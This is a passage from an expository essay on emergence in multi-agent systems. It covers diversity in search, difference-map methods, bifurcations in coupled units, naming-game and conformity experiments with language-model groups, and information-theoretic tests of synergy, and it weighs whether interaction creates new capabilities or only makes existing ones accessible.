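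This result also depends on the available methods. At a spacing of eight, random groups again outperformed groups of the best agents once jumps could be as long as 24. Reijula and Kuorikoski added a rising staircase to the random ring that agents with the right jumps could climb. Groups of the best agents generally did better there, except when the groups were large or climbing the staircase required many different jumps. In another model, candidate solutions are strings of twenty yes-or-no decisions, and each agent can flip certain combinations of them. Neither kind of group had a systematic advantage when the starting points and the order of methods were random.

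For groups of language models, these results suggest that adding a different agent should help if it can make a change that the others can't, and if that change can improve a solution where the others get stuck. A new persona that leads to the same revisions adds nothing in this model of problem solving.

### Easy rules that are hard to satisfy together

In all these examples, one searcher with every jump does as well as the group. Splitting a problem can still change the outcome, because it allows moves that would look like mistakes to a searcher judging them by every rule at once.

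A small puzzle similar to Sudoku shows how. The task is to fill a two-by-two grid with 1s and 2s so that no row or column repeats a digit, and the top left cell must be 1. Suppose the top row is currently 1 1 and the bottom row is 1 2. The top row and the left column each contain a repeat. Changing the top right cell to 2 fixes the top row but creates a repeat in the right column. Changing the bottom left cell to 2 fixes the left column but creates a repeat in the bottom row. Changing the bottom right cell to 1 gives four repeats. A program that changes one cell at a time, and accepts only changes that reduce the number of repeats, is therefore stuck.

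Suppose instead that one agent repairs only rows and another only columns, each with as few changes as possible. The row agent changes the top right cell, so both rows read 1 2. The column agent then has to change the bottom left cell to 2 and one cell in the right column. If it picks the bottom right cell, the puzzle is solved. If it picks the top right cell, the row agent may undo both changes on its next turn, and the two can repeat this cycle forever. Deciding such ties at random eventually breaks the cycle. The original program could also solve the puzzle if it accepted changes that leave the total the same, so this puzzle doesn't require two agents either.

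The geometry of the previous section makes the comparison more exact. Let rule $A$ accept only points on the horizontal axis, and let rule $B$ accept only the two points $(0,1)$ and $(s,0)$. The only solution is $(s,0)$. Rule $B$ is not convex, because it accepts two points but none of the points between them.

Suppose the draft starts at $(0,1)$ with $s = 0.8$. The joint update moves it to the average of the two repairs. Rule $A$ would move it to $(0,0)$ and rule $B$ would leave it alone, so it goes to $(0, 0.5)$. The average of the repairs from there is again $(0, 0.5)$, so the draft stays at a point that satisfies neither rule. If the rules take turns, $A$ moves the draft all the way to $(0,0)$. From there $(0.8, 0)$ is nearer than $(0,1)$, so $B$ moves the draft to $(0.8, 0)$, which is the solution.

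With $s = 2$, taking turns fails too. From $(0,0)$, the nearest point that $B$ accepts is now $(0,1)$, and the draft moves back and forth between these two points forever. In some cases the joint update works better than taking turns. From $(0,-2)$, averaging leads to $(1,0)$, then $(1.5,0)$, and on towards the solution at $(2,0)$. If the rules take turns and $A$ goes first, the draft moves to $(0,0)$ and enters the same cycle. If $B$ goes first, the draft reaches the solution in one move.

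### The difference map

Veit Elser, Ivan Rankenburg and Pierre Thibault described a way out of such cycles in *Searching with Iterated Maps* (2007), and applied it to problems as different as Sudoku and protein folding. Their method, the difference map, uses the same two repairs but combines them differently. In its simplest form it is

$$x \;\mapsto\; x + P_A\big(2P_B(x) - x\big) - P_B(x).$$

First, $B$ repairs $x$, giving $P_B(x)$. The method then goes twice as far from $x$ in that direction and uses $A$ to repair the result. Finally, it adds the difference between the two repaired points to $x$.

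With $s = 2$, the search starts at $(0,0)$, where taking turns got stuck. $B$ proposes $(0,1)$. Going twice as far gives $(0,2)$, which $A$ repairs to $(0,0)$. Subtracting $B$'s proposal from $A$'s gives $(0,-1)$, so $x$ moves to $(0,-1)$. The next step moves $x$ to $(0,-2)$. From there $(2,0)$ is nearer than $(0,1)$, so $B$ proposes $(2,0)$ instead, and $x$ moves to $(2,-2)$. At that point both rules propose $(2,0)$, so the difference is zero and the search ends. The answer is the shared proposal $(2,0)$, not the final value of $x$.

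The map leaves $x$ unchanged only when the two proposals coincide, and the point they share satisfies both rules. At a near miss, each step moves $x$ by the distance between the proposals until another candidate becomes the nearest, which can take many steps. From $(0,1)$, the search needs four steps when $s = 2$ and 52 when $s = 10$, so with a budget of ten steps its reach from that start falls from 1 to 0. If $B$ accepted only $(0,1)$, there would be no solution, and $x$ would drift downwards forever. On other non-convex problems, the map may wander or cycle, and it is not guaranteed to succeed.

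Sudoku has more than two rules. To handle this, Simon Gravel and Elser's *Divide and Concur* (2008) gives each rule its own copy of all the variables. The "divide" step changes each copy to satisfy its own rule, regardless of the others. The "concur" step replaces every copy with the average of all the copies. The difference map uses these two steps as its two repairs.

A Sudoku grid can be written as 729 numbers, one for each digit in each of the 81 cells, where 1 means that the digit is in the cell and 0 means that it isn't. The four rules are that each cell holds one digit and that each digit appears once in every row, once in every column and once in every block. Each rule divides the 729 numbers into sets of nine in which exactly one must be 1. Setting the largest number in each set to 1 and the others to 0 gives the nearest values that satisfy that rule, and takes almost no work. Finding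 the nearest values that satisfy all four rules would mean solving the puzzle.

The best reason for splitting a problem is that each rule is easy to satisfy exactly on its own, but satisfying all of them together is not. Gravel and Elser found that on 3SAT, a standard problem in logic, the running time of their method grew much like that of Walksat, a leading specialised program. They also improved on known solutions to some old sphere-packing problems.

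The four copies resemble four agents with one rule each, but one program runs them all, and how it combines their proposals matters as much as the split. Two agents that took turns would keep moving between $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$. One language model could take the requirements in turn, as with Scofield's constraints. A team therefore has an advantage over every available comparator only if no single model has all the necessary methods, for instance because those methods depend on different training or private data.

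These models, like Scofield's, fix the landscape before the search begins. Interaction can therefore change only which existing solutions the agents can reach, so none of the models can provide evidence that interaction creates new capabilities. Systems in which agents reshape the landscape by influencing one another need different mathematics.

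## Coupled agents with stable states that none has alone

When each agent's next move depends on what the others are doing, the group can acquire stable states that no agent has alone. This is the strongest argument from dynamical systems theory that emergence creates new capabilities.

### Two units that sustain each other

Suppose two units have activity levels $x$ and $y$. Each loses activity at a steady rate and gains it from the other:

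$$x' = -x + \tanh(g\,y), \qquad y' = -y + \tanh(g\,x).$$

The prime means rate of change, and $g$ is the strength of the coupling. The function $\tanh$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from $-1$ to $1$ and is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1.

Without coupling, $g = 0$ and $x' = -x$, so each unit's activity decays to 0 from any starting value. The uncoupled pair therefore has one attractor, $(0,0)$.

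With coupling, a fixed point must satisfy $x = \tanh(gy)$ and $y = \tanh(gx)$. The two levels must be equal, because if $x$ were larger than $y$, then $\tanh(gx)$ would be larger than $\tanh(gy)$, making $y$ larger than $x$, a contradiction. Both equations therefore reduce to $x = \tanh(gx)$. For $g \leq 1$, the only solution is 0. For $g > 1$, the curve $\tanh(gx)$ leaves the origin more steeply than the line $x$, then flattens and crosses the line again. At $g = 2$, it crosses at about 0.96 and, by symmetry, at about $-0.96$.

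To see which of these points are stable, replace $\tanh(gx)$ by $gx$, which is accurate near zero. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

$$(x+y)' = (g-1)(x+y), \qquad (x-y)' = -(g+1)(x-y).$$

Any difference between the units dies out. Their sum also dies out if $g < 1$, but grows if $g > 1$. As $g$ passes 1, the resting state loses its stability and two new attractors appear, one on each side of it. Such a change in the number or stability of fixed points is called a bifurcation. At $g = 2$, every starting point with $x + y > 0$ leads to $(0.96, 0.96)$, and every starting point with $x + y < 0$ leads to $(-0.96, -0.96)$.

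The new states give the pair a memory. Suppose someone pushes both units up to 0.96 and lets go. Uncoupled units drop below 0.01 after about 4.6 units of time, and an observer with a coarse instrument can no longer tell whether the push was up or down. The coupled pair stays at 0.96, so the observer can still tell the direction of the push much later.

A single unit can also have this memory if it feeds its output back to itself. It then obeys $x' = -x + \tanh(gx)$, which has the same stable levels at $g = 2$. The coupling therefore adds memory only in comparison with a unit that lacks this feedback. Both systems need a closed loop that amplifies small deviations.

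### Smale's dead cells

Coupling can also produce oscillation. *A Mathematical Model of Two Cells Via Turing's Equation* (Smale, 1976, a reprint of work from 1974) describes two similar cells that exchange chemicals through a membrane. In each cell alone, the concentrations settle at constant values, and Smale calls such a cell "inert or dead". Once joined, the two cells pulse forever. *Diffusive coupling of two well-mixed compartments elucidates elementary principles* (2020) adds that they pulse in opposite phase, and that the Min proteins of living bacteria have the same property.

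The result is surprising because diffusion evens out concentrations. Nijholt, Pereira and colleagues (2023) report in *Chaotic behavior in diffusively coupled systems* that weak coupling cannot destabilise the common resting state and very strong coupling stabilises it, so only coupling of intermediate strength can destabilise it.

A simpler example with two chemicals shows why. Let $u$ and $v$ be the differences between the cells in the two concentrations, and $\alpha$ the coupling strength. Suppose the second chemical crosses the membrane a hundred times as easily as the first:

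$$u' = u - 2v - 0.02\,\alpha u, \qquad v' = 2u - 2v - 2\alpha v.$$

The first chemical promotes its own growth, and the second inhibits the first. At $\alpha = 0$, the inhibition is strong enough that differences between the cells in both chemicals die out. Diffusion evens out the second chemical much faster than the first, so when $\alpha$ is between about 1.04 and 48, the inhibition is too weak to stop the cells' concentrations from diverging. Above 48, diffusion is strong enough to even out the first chemical too.

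In this example the cells move apart without oscillating, at least near the resting state. Smale's cells each have four variables, which makes oscillation possible. Barkmeijer's *Periodic attractors as a result of diffusion* later gave an example with two variables per cell, in a system that never settles although its values stay bounded. *Coupling functions* (2017), a review, gives an explicit example in which oscillation starts when the coupling strength exceeds 0.6512. Nijholt and colleagues extend the idea from regular oscillation to chaos. They prove that networks of identical, individually stable units with at least four variables each can behave chaotically if the network is not too symmetric and the units and their coupling are chosen suitably. The proof establishes that such systems exist but not how common they are.

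### The point and its stability

A defender of the accessibility reading can reply that the point $(0.96, 0.96)$ was in the plane before the units were coupled. Smale's pulse likewise passes only through combinations of concentrations that the cells could have had without being coupled.

The location already existed in the plane, but the coupling made it stable, as with the new valley on the ball's hilly surface. Stability depends on the equations rather than the plane, and before the coupling only $(0,0)$ attracted nearby states. The coupling therefore created a capability, if a capability is a tendency to end up in a particular state and stay there.

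We can state the disagreement more precisely in terms of reach. Suppose the task is to be within 0.05 of $(0.96, 0.96)$ after ten units of time, with both levels starting at random between $-1$ and $1$. The coupled pair at $g = 2$ succeeds about half the time, and the uncoupled pair never does. More time doesn't help the uncoupled pair, because it only moves closer to zero. So unlike the forty-step proof, this state isn't latent in the uncoupled pair.

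This contrast holds only without noise. Suppose random disturbances make each isolated unit fluctuate around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The probability that both units exceed 0.9 at the same moment is then about one in 87 billion. The state is therefore latent in the isolated units, but too rare to be useful. Language models normally sample their outputs at random, so for them a new attractor usually makes an already possible state much more likely, rather than making an impossible state possible.

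### Three different changes

The argument so far concerns new attractors, but interaction can change a system in other ways, and people describe all of them as emergence. One equation covers the first two:

$$m' = -m + \tanh[\beta(m + h)].$$

With $h = 0$ and $\beta = g$, this is the equation for the coupled pair when both units have the same level $m$. The number $h$ adds a bias towards one side.

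| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A wider basin | $\beta = 2$, $h = 0$: half of the starts between $-1$ and $1$ lead to the positive state | $\beta = 2$, $h = 0.1$: 60% of them do |
| A new attractor | $\beta = 0.9$, $h = 0$: every start leads to 0 | $\beta = 2$, $h = 0$: starts lead to 0.96 or $-0.96$ |
| A larger state space | The state is $m$ | The state is $m$ and the contents of a shared file |

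A wider basin of attraction fits the accessibility reading, because the same stable states exist and the system reaches one of them more often. A new attractor fits the creation reading better. Putting two one-dimensional systems side by side enlarges the state space from a line to a plane, but without coupling, every attractor of the pair is just a combination of one attractor from each system.

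Groups of language models can enlarge their state space more substantially by building tools. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) discusses agents that write tools and leave them where other agents can use and recombine them, so that "the space of available affordances grows endogenously". An affordance is something the environment lets an agent do. Once one agent has written a working program, the others can do in one step what they couldn't do reliably before. But a single agent with the same file access could also write tools and reuse them later. The paper is a perspective piece and doesn't compare groups with such an agent.

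### Two recent theories

*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) applies bifurcation theory to groups of agents that gain by doing different things. In each encounter, two agents choose Go or Defer. If both choose Go, each gets $-1$. If they choose differently, the one that chooses Go gets 6 and the other gets 2. If both choose Defer, each gets 3, so either would do better by switching to Go alone.

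If agents have no way to tell themselves apart, their best equilibrium is to choose at random. When the partner goes half the time, Go yields $(-1 + 6)/2 = 2.5$ on average and Defer yields $(2 + 3)/2 = 2.5$, so neither choice is better. If something assigns one agent to go and the other to defer, the two agents average $(6 + 2)/2 = 4$.

In the model, that something comes from the agents' own history. Each agent has a record of its past choices, which gradually fades. When two agents meet, each gets a noisy signal of how its record compares with the other's. It goes if its own record seems to lean further towards Go and defers otherwise, and the choice is added to its record. Near the state in which nobody has a role, an agent's record $\omega$ follows

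$$\omega' = -\gamma(1 - \Lambda)\,\omega + \text{noise},$$

where $\gamma$ is the rate of fading and $\Lambda$ is what Puelma Touzel calls the social loop gain. It is the product of how long records last, how well agents interpret the signals, how clear the signals are and how strongly the rules of the encounter tie records to roles, with a further factor for how agents are paired. If $\Lambda < 1$, accidental differences fade. If $\Lambda > 1$, they grow until the population splits into agents that usually go and agents that usually defer. This is the same condition as $g > 1$ for the two units, except that here the agents move apart.

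Puelma Touzel applies this to the patchwork AGI of Tomašev and colleagues. Whoever runs the platform can raise $\Lambda$ without changing any agent. For example, pairing agents from opposite ends of the ranking doubles the gain from random pairing, so a population at $\Lambda = 0.6$ would move to 1.2 and split into roles. Puelma Touzel concludes that "per-agent capability evaluations will not detect it". Someone with access to all the records might still predict the split, because in this model the variance of the records is proportional to $1/(1-\Lambda)$ below the threshold. At $\Lambda = 0.9$, the variance is ten times what it would be without feedback.

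The conclusion about testing seems right within the model, but the model gives less support than one might expect to the idea that emergence creates new capabilities. Both roles are available from the beginning, and Puelma Touzel says that the equation for the rules selects among existing rules without creating new ones. A coordinator tossing a coin for each pair would also achieve the average of 4. The work is theoretical, with simulations but no experimental data, and Puelma Touzel warns that language models depart from rational play in ways the theory doesn't capture.

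Li and Lu (2026), in *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, published in November, treat capability itself as the variable. Let $S$ be a system's capability on a scale from 0 to 1, with

$$S' = \mathcal{F}(S) - S,$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ describes how existing capability supports further capability. Li and Lu assume that $\mathcal{F}(0) = 0$ and that the returns diminish as $S$ grows. If the slope $\Gamma = \mathcal{F}'(0)$ is at most 1, the only fixed point is zero. If $\Gamma > 1$, there is exactly one positive fixed point, and it is stable. With $\mathcal{F}(S) = 1 - e^{-\Gamma S}$ and $\Gamma = 2$, for example, capability settles at about 0.80.

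Li and Lu prefer this criterion to a threshold chosen by judgment, since the number of solutions changes at $\Gamma = 1$ regardless of anyone's opinion. But a chosen threshold is hard to avoid in practice. At $\Gamma = 1.01$ the new fixed point is at about 0.02, and someone still has to decide whether that is enough to count. This work is also theoretical, and nobody has shown that the capability of a group of language models follows such an equation.

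### Naming games between language models

Experiments on conventions come closer to showing new stable states in real models. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play a naming game. At each step, the program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points; otherwise, both lose 50. Each agent sees the results of its last five rounds. The prompt doesn't mention a larger group.

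In the standard setting, 24 agents chose from ten letters. The agents in each group were copies of one model: Llama-2-70b-Chat, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the groups eventually agreed on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for every model except Llama 2. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from up to 26 letters.

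The groups favored particular letters, and individual preferences did not always explain this. When the options were Q and M, agents of all four models chose each about equally often if they had no memory of earlier rounds, but the groups settled on M more often. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced how the bias arose in Llama 3.1. The model chose M 50.8% of the time on its first move and 48.7% on its second, neither significantly different from half, and 56.3% on its third.

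This happens because the model doesn't treat the letters alike once it has a history. After an agent had played M against Q and then Q against M, failing both times, it chose M next in 84.8% of cases. With the letters swapped throughout, an unbiased agent would choose Q equally often, but Llama 3.1 chose Q in only 45.1% of cases. Later rounds amplify such differences, because an agent that meets M more often has more successes with M.

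The researchers tested how firmly the groups held their conventions by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and which letter the group had adopted. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started out agreeing on Q abandoned it even when no such agents were added. Flint Ashery and colleagues describe the preferred convention as having a larger and deeper basin of attraction.

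In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the models may just be repeating what they read about such games in training. They gave the game's description to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled. Most models recognised a coordination game and said that the best strategy is to repeat a successful move. Fewer predicted how the game would end for the group. Barrie and Törnberg also argue that the simulation code makes the last matched name more likely to succeed again, so agreement is partly built in.

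In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli point out that, from each model's perspective, it was facing only one partner. If every agent kept the first name that worked, different pairs would lock in different names and the group would never agree. A memorised script also wouldn't explain why small minorities can overturn a convention. Their best argument seems to be the bias itself, because knowing the literature on coordination games may lead a model to repeat what worked, but it wouldn't lead a group to prefer M to Q.

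That is consistent with the accessibility reading, because the individual model already responded unevenly to mirror-image histories before the group formed. Someone could have found this by showing one copy of the model the right history.

### What group size changes

A follow-up study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, illustrates this point through its method. Flint, Aiello and colleagues, who published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026, reduced the game to two words and a memory of five rounds, which leaves 1,365 possible memories. For each memory, they extracted the model's probability of choosing either word. They then used these probabilities to simulate groups, and checked that the simulations closely matched groups that query the model directly.

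They tested Phi-4, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B (a model of the Qwen family) and Llama 3.1 70B on eleven pairs of socially charged words. With 24 agents and 1,000 runs per case, they found three departures from the individual preference:

- Amplification: Llama agents lean towards "Mexican" over "American", and groups settle on it more often than the individual preference would suggest.
- Creation of a bias: agents that are neutral between "White" and "African" form groups that favor "African".
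- Reversal: single Llama agents prefer "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favor "gay".

The outcomes also depend on the model. The four models have almost the same individual tendencies when choosing between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settle on "her", while groups of GPT and Llama agents settle on "his". A simpler mathematical version of the game, in which each agent has a fixed bias that its memory doesn't affect, produces amplification but neither of the other two effects.

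Larger groups are more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", 59.9% of runs ended on "African" with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100 and 100% to three significant figures with 1,000. The group size at which the outcome becomes certain ranges from 2 agents for Llama on "short" and "tall" to around 10,000 for Qwen on "Black" and "White".

The explanation uses a mean-field equation, which describes a very large group by the share of agents in each condition and ignores chance. Let $x_k$ be the share of agents with memory $k$, and $P_k(i,j)$ the probability that an agent with memory $i$ has memory $k$ after meeting an agent with memory $j$. Then

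$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = -x_k + \sum_i \sum_j x_i x_j P_k(i,j).$$

The first term counts agents who leave condition $k$, and the sum counts those who enter it. The fixed points are usually the two states in which all agents remember only the same single word. For most models and word pairs, either only the favored word's state is stable, or both states are stable and the starting point lies in the favored word's basin. In one of the few exceptions, Llama with "less" and "more", both states are unstable and large groups remain mixed.

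Adding agents to an already large group reduces the effect of chance but doesn't create new attractors, because the number of agents doesn't appear in this equation. Among 24 unbiased agents, the share who happen to pick a given word first has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, which is often enough to push a group into the other basin. Among 10,000 agents, the standard deviation is half a percentage point. The rise from 59.9% to 100% is therefore mostly due to larger groups more reliably reaching a state that smaller groups could already reach.

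The table of 1,365 memories also qualifies the claim that the members show no bias alone. Flint and colleagues measure individual bias with an empty memory, which is only one of the 1,365 conditions. An ordinary test of a single model would miss what the group does, but their simulations show that testing the model with all the memories would be enough to predict it.

### A measured version of the two-unit example

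A third experiment matches the equation for $m$ directly. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues studied groups in which each agent supports one of two opinions. At each step, one agent sees a list of everyone else's opinions and states which it supports. It has no memory of earlier steps. Let $m$ be the share supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first was in almost all cases close to

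$$P(m) = \tfrac12\{1 + \tanh[\beta(m + h)]\}.$$

Here $\beta$ measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and $h$ is the model's own bias. Since an agent's average response is $2P(m) - 1 = \tanh[\beta(m+h)]$, a large group drifts according to the equation used for the three changes above.

Two stable states exist only if $\beta > 1$ and the bias is small enough, below about 0.27 at $\beta = 2$. With $\beta = 2$ and a bias of 0.1, an agent that sees an even split picks the first opinion 60% of the time, but a group that starts on the side of the second opinion can stay there, with about 97% supporting it. De Marzo and colleagues found that over 60% of opinion pairs fell in the region with two stable states for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. They then started groups on the side the model disfavors, using 20 pairs per model and ten runs for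 each. The predicted boundary correctly separated the groups that stayed there from those that switched to the favored side.

This is good evidence that interaction among language models can produce stable states that contradict each model's own preference. It is weaker evidence that several agents are needed. All the agents run the same model, none has memory, and their names change at every step, so the group is in effect one model that repeatedly updates a list of 50 entries. A single model updating its own list would follow the same equation. The new stable states come from the closed loop, as they did with the two units.

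### Whether a convention is a capability

A naming group settles on a letter that was on the list from the start, and any member could have chosen it on the first move. If the task is to produce the letter M, the group has created nothing new, and a single agent already succeeds about half the time.

If 24 agents each chose between two letters at random, they would all choose the same one about once in 8.4 million attempts. With ten letters, the chance would be about one in $10^{23}$. After about 15 rounds of play, the agents usually agree. The group has acquired a capability if we measure capability by how often two agents who have not yet met choose the same name.

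Agents instructed to choose the first letter in the alphabet would agree at once, without interacting. When the list covered the whole alphabet, most agents chose A without being told to, and the groups settled on A. Interaction lets agents agree without a rule that they all share in advance. This is a real advantage when nobody can issue such a rule, but a weak one when a single operator writes all the prompts.

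A collective bias is harder to count as a capability, because neither word is a better answer than the other. It is a new tendency of the group, and it may matter as much as a new skill to someone worried about safety, but it doesn't show that the group can solve anything its members can't. A stable state also doesn't show whether the agents' messages together carry information that no single message has, which requires a test of synergy.

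Conventions also differ from proofs in what makes an answer acceptable. In a naming game, the agents make a name right by converging on it, whereas a proof is valid or invalid whatever the group believes. For coupling to help with a theorem, it has to make valid proofs stable and faulty ones unstable. Huang and Yang try to do this through repeated verification in their olympiad loop. Conformity alone doesn't have this effect, and a group that follows its majority as strongly as many of De Marzo and colleagues' groups did could hold on to a faulty proof as firmly as to a valid one.

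## Measuring synergy between agents

Information theorists call information synergistic when two messages provide it together but neither provides any of it alone. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it. Someone with only one letter learns nothing about the content. Some researchers now propose synergy as the test of whether a group of agents is more than a collection of individuals.

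### Splitting information into parts

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the average amount by which knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. If $Y$ is a fair coin toss, the mutual information is one bit when $X$ reveals the result and zero when $X$ is unrelated to it.

*Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced partial information decomposition, which divides the information that two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as the messages of two agents, provide about a target $Y$, such as the right answer. Unique information comes from only one source, redundant information is available from each source alone, and synergistic information is available only from the two together. *Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) illustrates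 this with a pair of eyes. Colour is redundant because either eye can see it alone, while stereoscopic depth is synergistic because it requires both.

In symbols, with $\mathrm{Un}_1$ and $\mathrm{Un}_2$ for the unique information in each source,

$$I(X_1;Y) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_1, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_2,$$

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_1 + \mathrm{Un}_2 + \mathrm{Syn}.$$

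The standard example of synergy is exclusive-or. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent fair coin tosses, written as 0 or 1, and let $Y$ be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Knowing $X_1$ leaves $Y$ equally likely to be 0 or 1, because $Y$ still depends on the toss $X_2$. So $X_1$ alone gives zero bits about $Y$, and so does $X_2$. Together they determine $Y$ and give one bit. If none of the four terms can be negative, the first two equations imply that the redundant and unique information are zero, so the whole bit is synergy.

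Most cases aren't this clean, because there are three equations and four unknowns. Subtracting the first two equations from the third gives only a difference:

$$\mathrm{Syn} - \mathrm{Red} = I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_1;Y) - I(X_2;Y).$$

Suppose $Y$ is 1 only if both coins show 1. Each coin alone gives 0.311 bits about $Y$ and the two together give 0.811, so synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.189 bits. Redundancy could be anything from 0 to 0.311 bits, so synergy could be anything from 0.189 to 0.5.

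Choosing a value requires one more definition. A common choice sets redundancy equal to the smaller of $I(X_1;Y)$ and $I(X_2;Y)$, which gives 0.5 bits of synergy here. Another defines synergy as the most information one can disclose about $Y$ without revealing anything about either coin individually. Here, one can disclose whether the coins match. If they differ, $Y$ must be 0, and if they match, $Y$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Knowing whether they match therefore removes 0.311 of the 0.811 bits of uncertainty about $Y$, so the synergy is 0.311 bits. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 proposed definitions and find no consensus. Researchers have also proved that no definition can have all the properties they want.

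The choice of redundancy measure can produce synergy where one would expect none. If the target is a copy of both coins, each coin provides one bit about it, and the two together provide two bits. Since the coins are independent, it seems natural that each bit is unique. Williams and Beer's own measure takes, for each value of the target, the smallest amount of information that any source gives about it, and averages the results. It finds one bit of redundancy here, which by the equations also means one bit of synergy. Liardi and colleagues explain that the measure compares amounts of information without checking whether the content is the same. The smaller-of-the-two rule has the same flaw.

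### Three tests and their weaknesses

Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that a system is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. They say AI researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" so loosely that nobody can compare or dispute their claims. They recommend three tests from the theory that Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) set out in *Reconciling emergences*.

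That theory calls a feature of the whole emergent if it predicts something about the system's future that no single part predicts. For example, a row of bits might jump to a random arrangement at each step, except that an even number of 1s stays even and an odd number stays odd. No single bit predicts anything about the next step, but the row's parity (whether the number of 1s is even or odd) predicts its own future perfectly. Because parity is computed from the bits, the data processing inequality implies that someone who knows every bit gains nothing from also learning the parity. Parity is therefore emergent relative to the single bits but not relative to the complete row.

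*Emergence capacity* tests whether a system could have any emergent feature. For agents $i$ and $j$, the sources are their current states and the target is their joint state one step later. The researcher computes the synergy for every pair and takes the median. The researcher doesn't have to guess in advance which feature of the group matters, but the test misses synergy among three or more agents. For example, in a row of three or more bits that preserves its parity, every pair scores zero. The result also depends on the definition of redundancy, which is a particular problem when the target is a joint state. Under Williams and Beer's measure, two agents that ignore each other and each repeat their own random bit would score one bit of synergy.

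The *unique information* test checks whether a particular feature $V$ of the whole has information about the system's next state that no part has. Riedl and Rosas consider it the most rigorous of the tests, but it requires the full statistics of how the parts behave together. Ten two-state agents have 1,024 joint states and about a million possible transitions between them, far more than a researcher can estimate from a short game.

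The *practical criterion* compares how well the feature predicts its own future with the sum of what the parts predict about it:

$$\Psi = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1}).$$

In the parity example this is $1 - 0 = 1$. Rosas and colleagues also found a positive score, 0.58, for the moving patterns in Conway's Game of Life. The criterion needs only pairwise statistics and no definition of redundancy. Its weakness is that it subtracts information the parts share once for every part. Suppose a feature provides one bit about its own future, and each of ten agents provides the same 0.2 bits of it. The score is $1 - 10 \times 0.2 = -1$, although no agent provides the other 0.8 bits. Similarly, the score was negative in Rosas and colleagues' simulation of ten flocking birds when the birds circled close together. A positive score therefore indicates emergence, but a negative score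 is inconclusive.

Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, correct for this by adding the shared information back. In the example with ten agents, the criterion subtracts the shared 0.2 bits nine extra times, so adding back $9 \times 0.2 = 1.8$ bits gives the correct value of 0.8. But measuring the shared information requires a definition of redundancy, and the criterion was meant to avoid needing one.

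### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied two of these tests, emergence capacity and the practical criterion, to groups of language models. In each round of a game, ten agents each name a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses or know how many others there are. The only feedback they get is whether the total was too high or too low.

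Agents that all reason alike usually fail. Suppose ten agents have a target of 237. If everyone guesses 23, the sum is 230, and if everyone guesses 24, it is 240, so the group keeps alternating between the two. It would succeed if, for example, seven agents said 24 and three said 23, but nobody assigns these roles.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The plain prompt explains the game and recommends binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gives each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt keeps the personas and adds an instruction to think about what others might guess and adjust one's own guesses to complement the group.

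Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts, but the information measures did. Except where noted, the table gives pooled p-values (the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect).

| Measure | Plain | Persona | Think about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion | $1.5 \times 10^{-16}$ | $6.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.02 |
| Share of groups with significant emergence capacity | 37% | 44% | 18% |
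| Emergence capacity, finer scale, time trend removed | 0.0004 | $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.991 |
| Emergence capacity, finer scale, binary-search behaviour removed | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |
| Three agents jointly predict the group's next error | 0.974 | 0.846 | $3.5 \times 10^{-14}$ |

The practical criterion gives the steadier evidence. The feature $V$ is the group's error, the amount by which the sum misses the target. Pooled across all groups, the score stayed clearly positive after Riedl removed the behaviour expected of simple binary searchers. This checked whether the error predicts itself only because the program adds up the guesses and tells everyone the direction of the miss. The effect is weak in any single group, though. Only about 3.5% of groups were significant at the 5% level, fewer than chance alone should produce, so the evidence comes entirely from pooling hundreds of games.

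The emergence-capacity results are much less stable. Riedl normally sorted guesses into two classes, high and low, but repeated the analysis with three because using two might inflate the synergy. With three classes, the plain and persona groups show synergy after one correction, while only the "think about others" groups show it after the other. Riedl considers the binary-search correction stricter and attributes the 0.991 to sparse data. That may be right, but we can't use this test to determine which prompt produces synergy when the result reverses depending on the correction.

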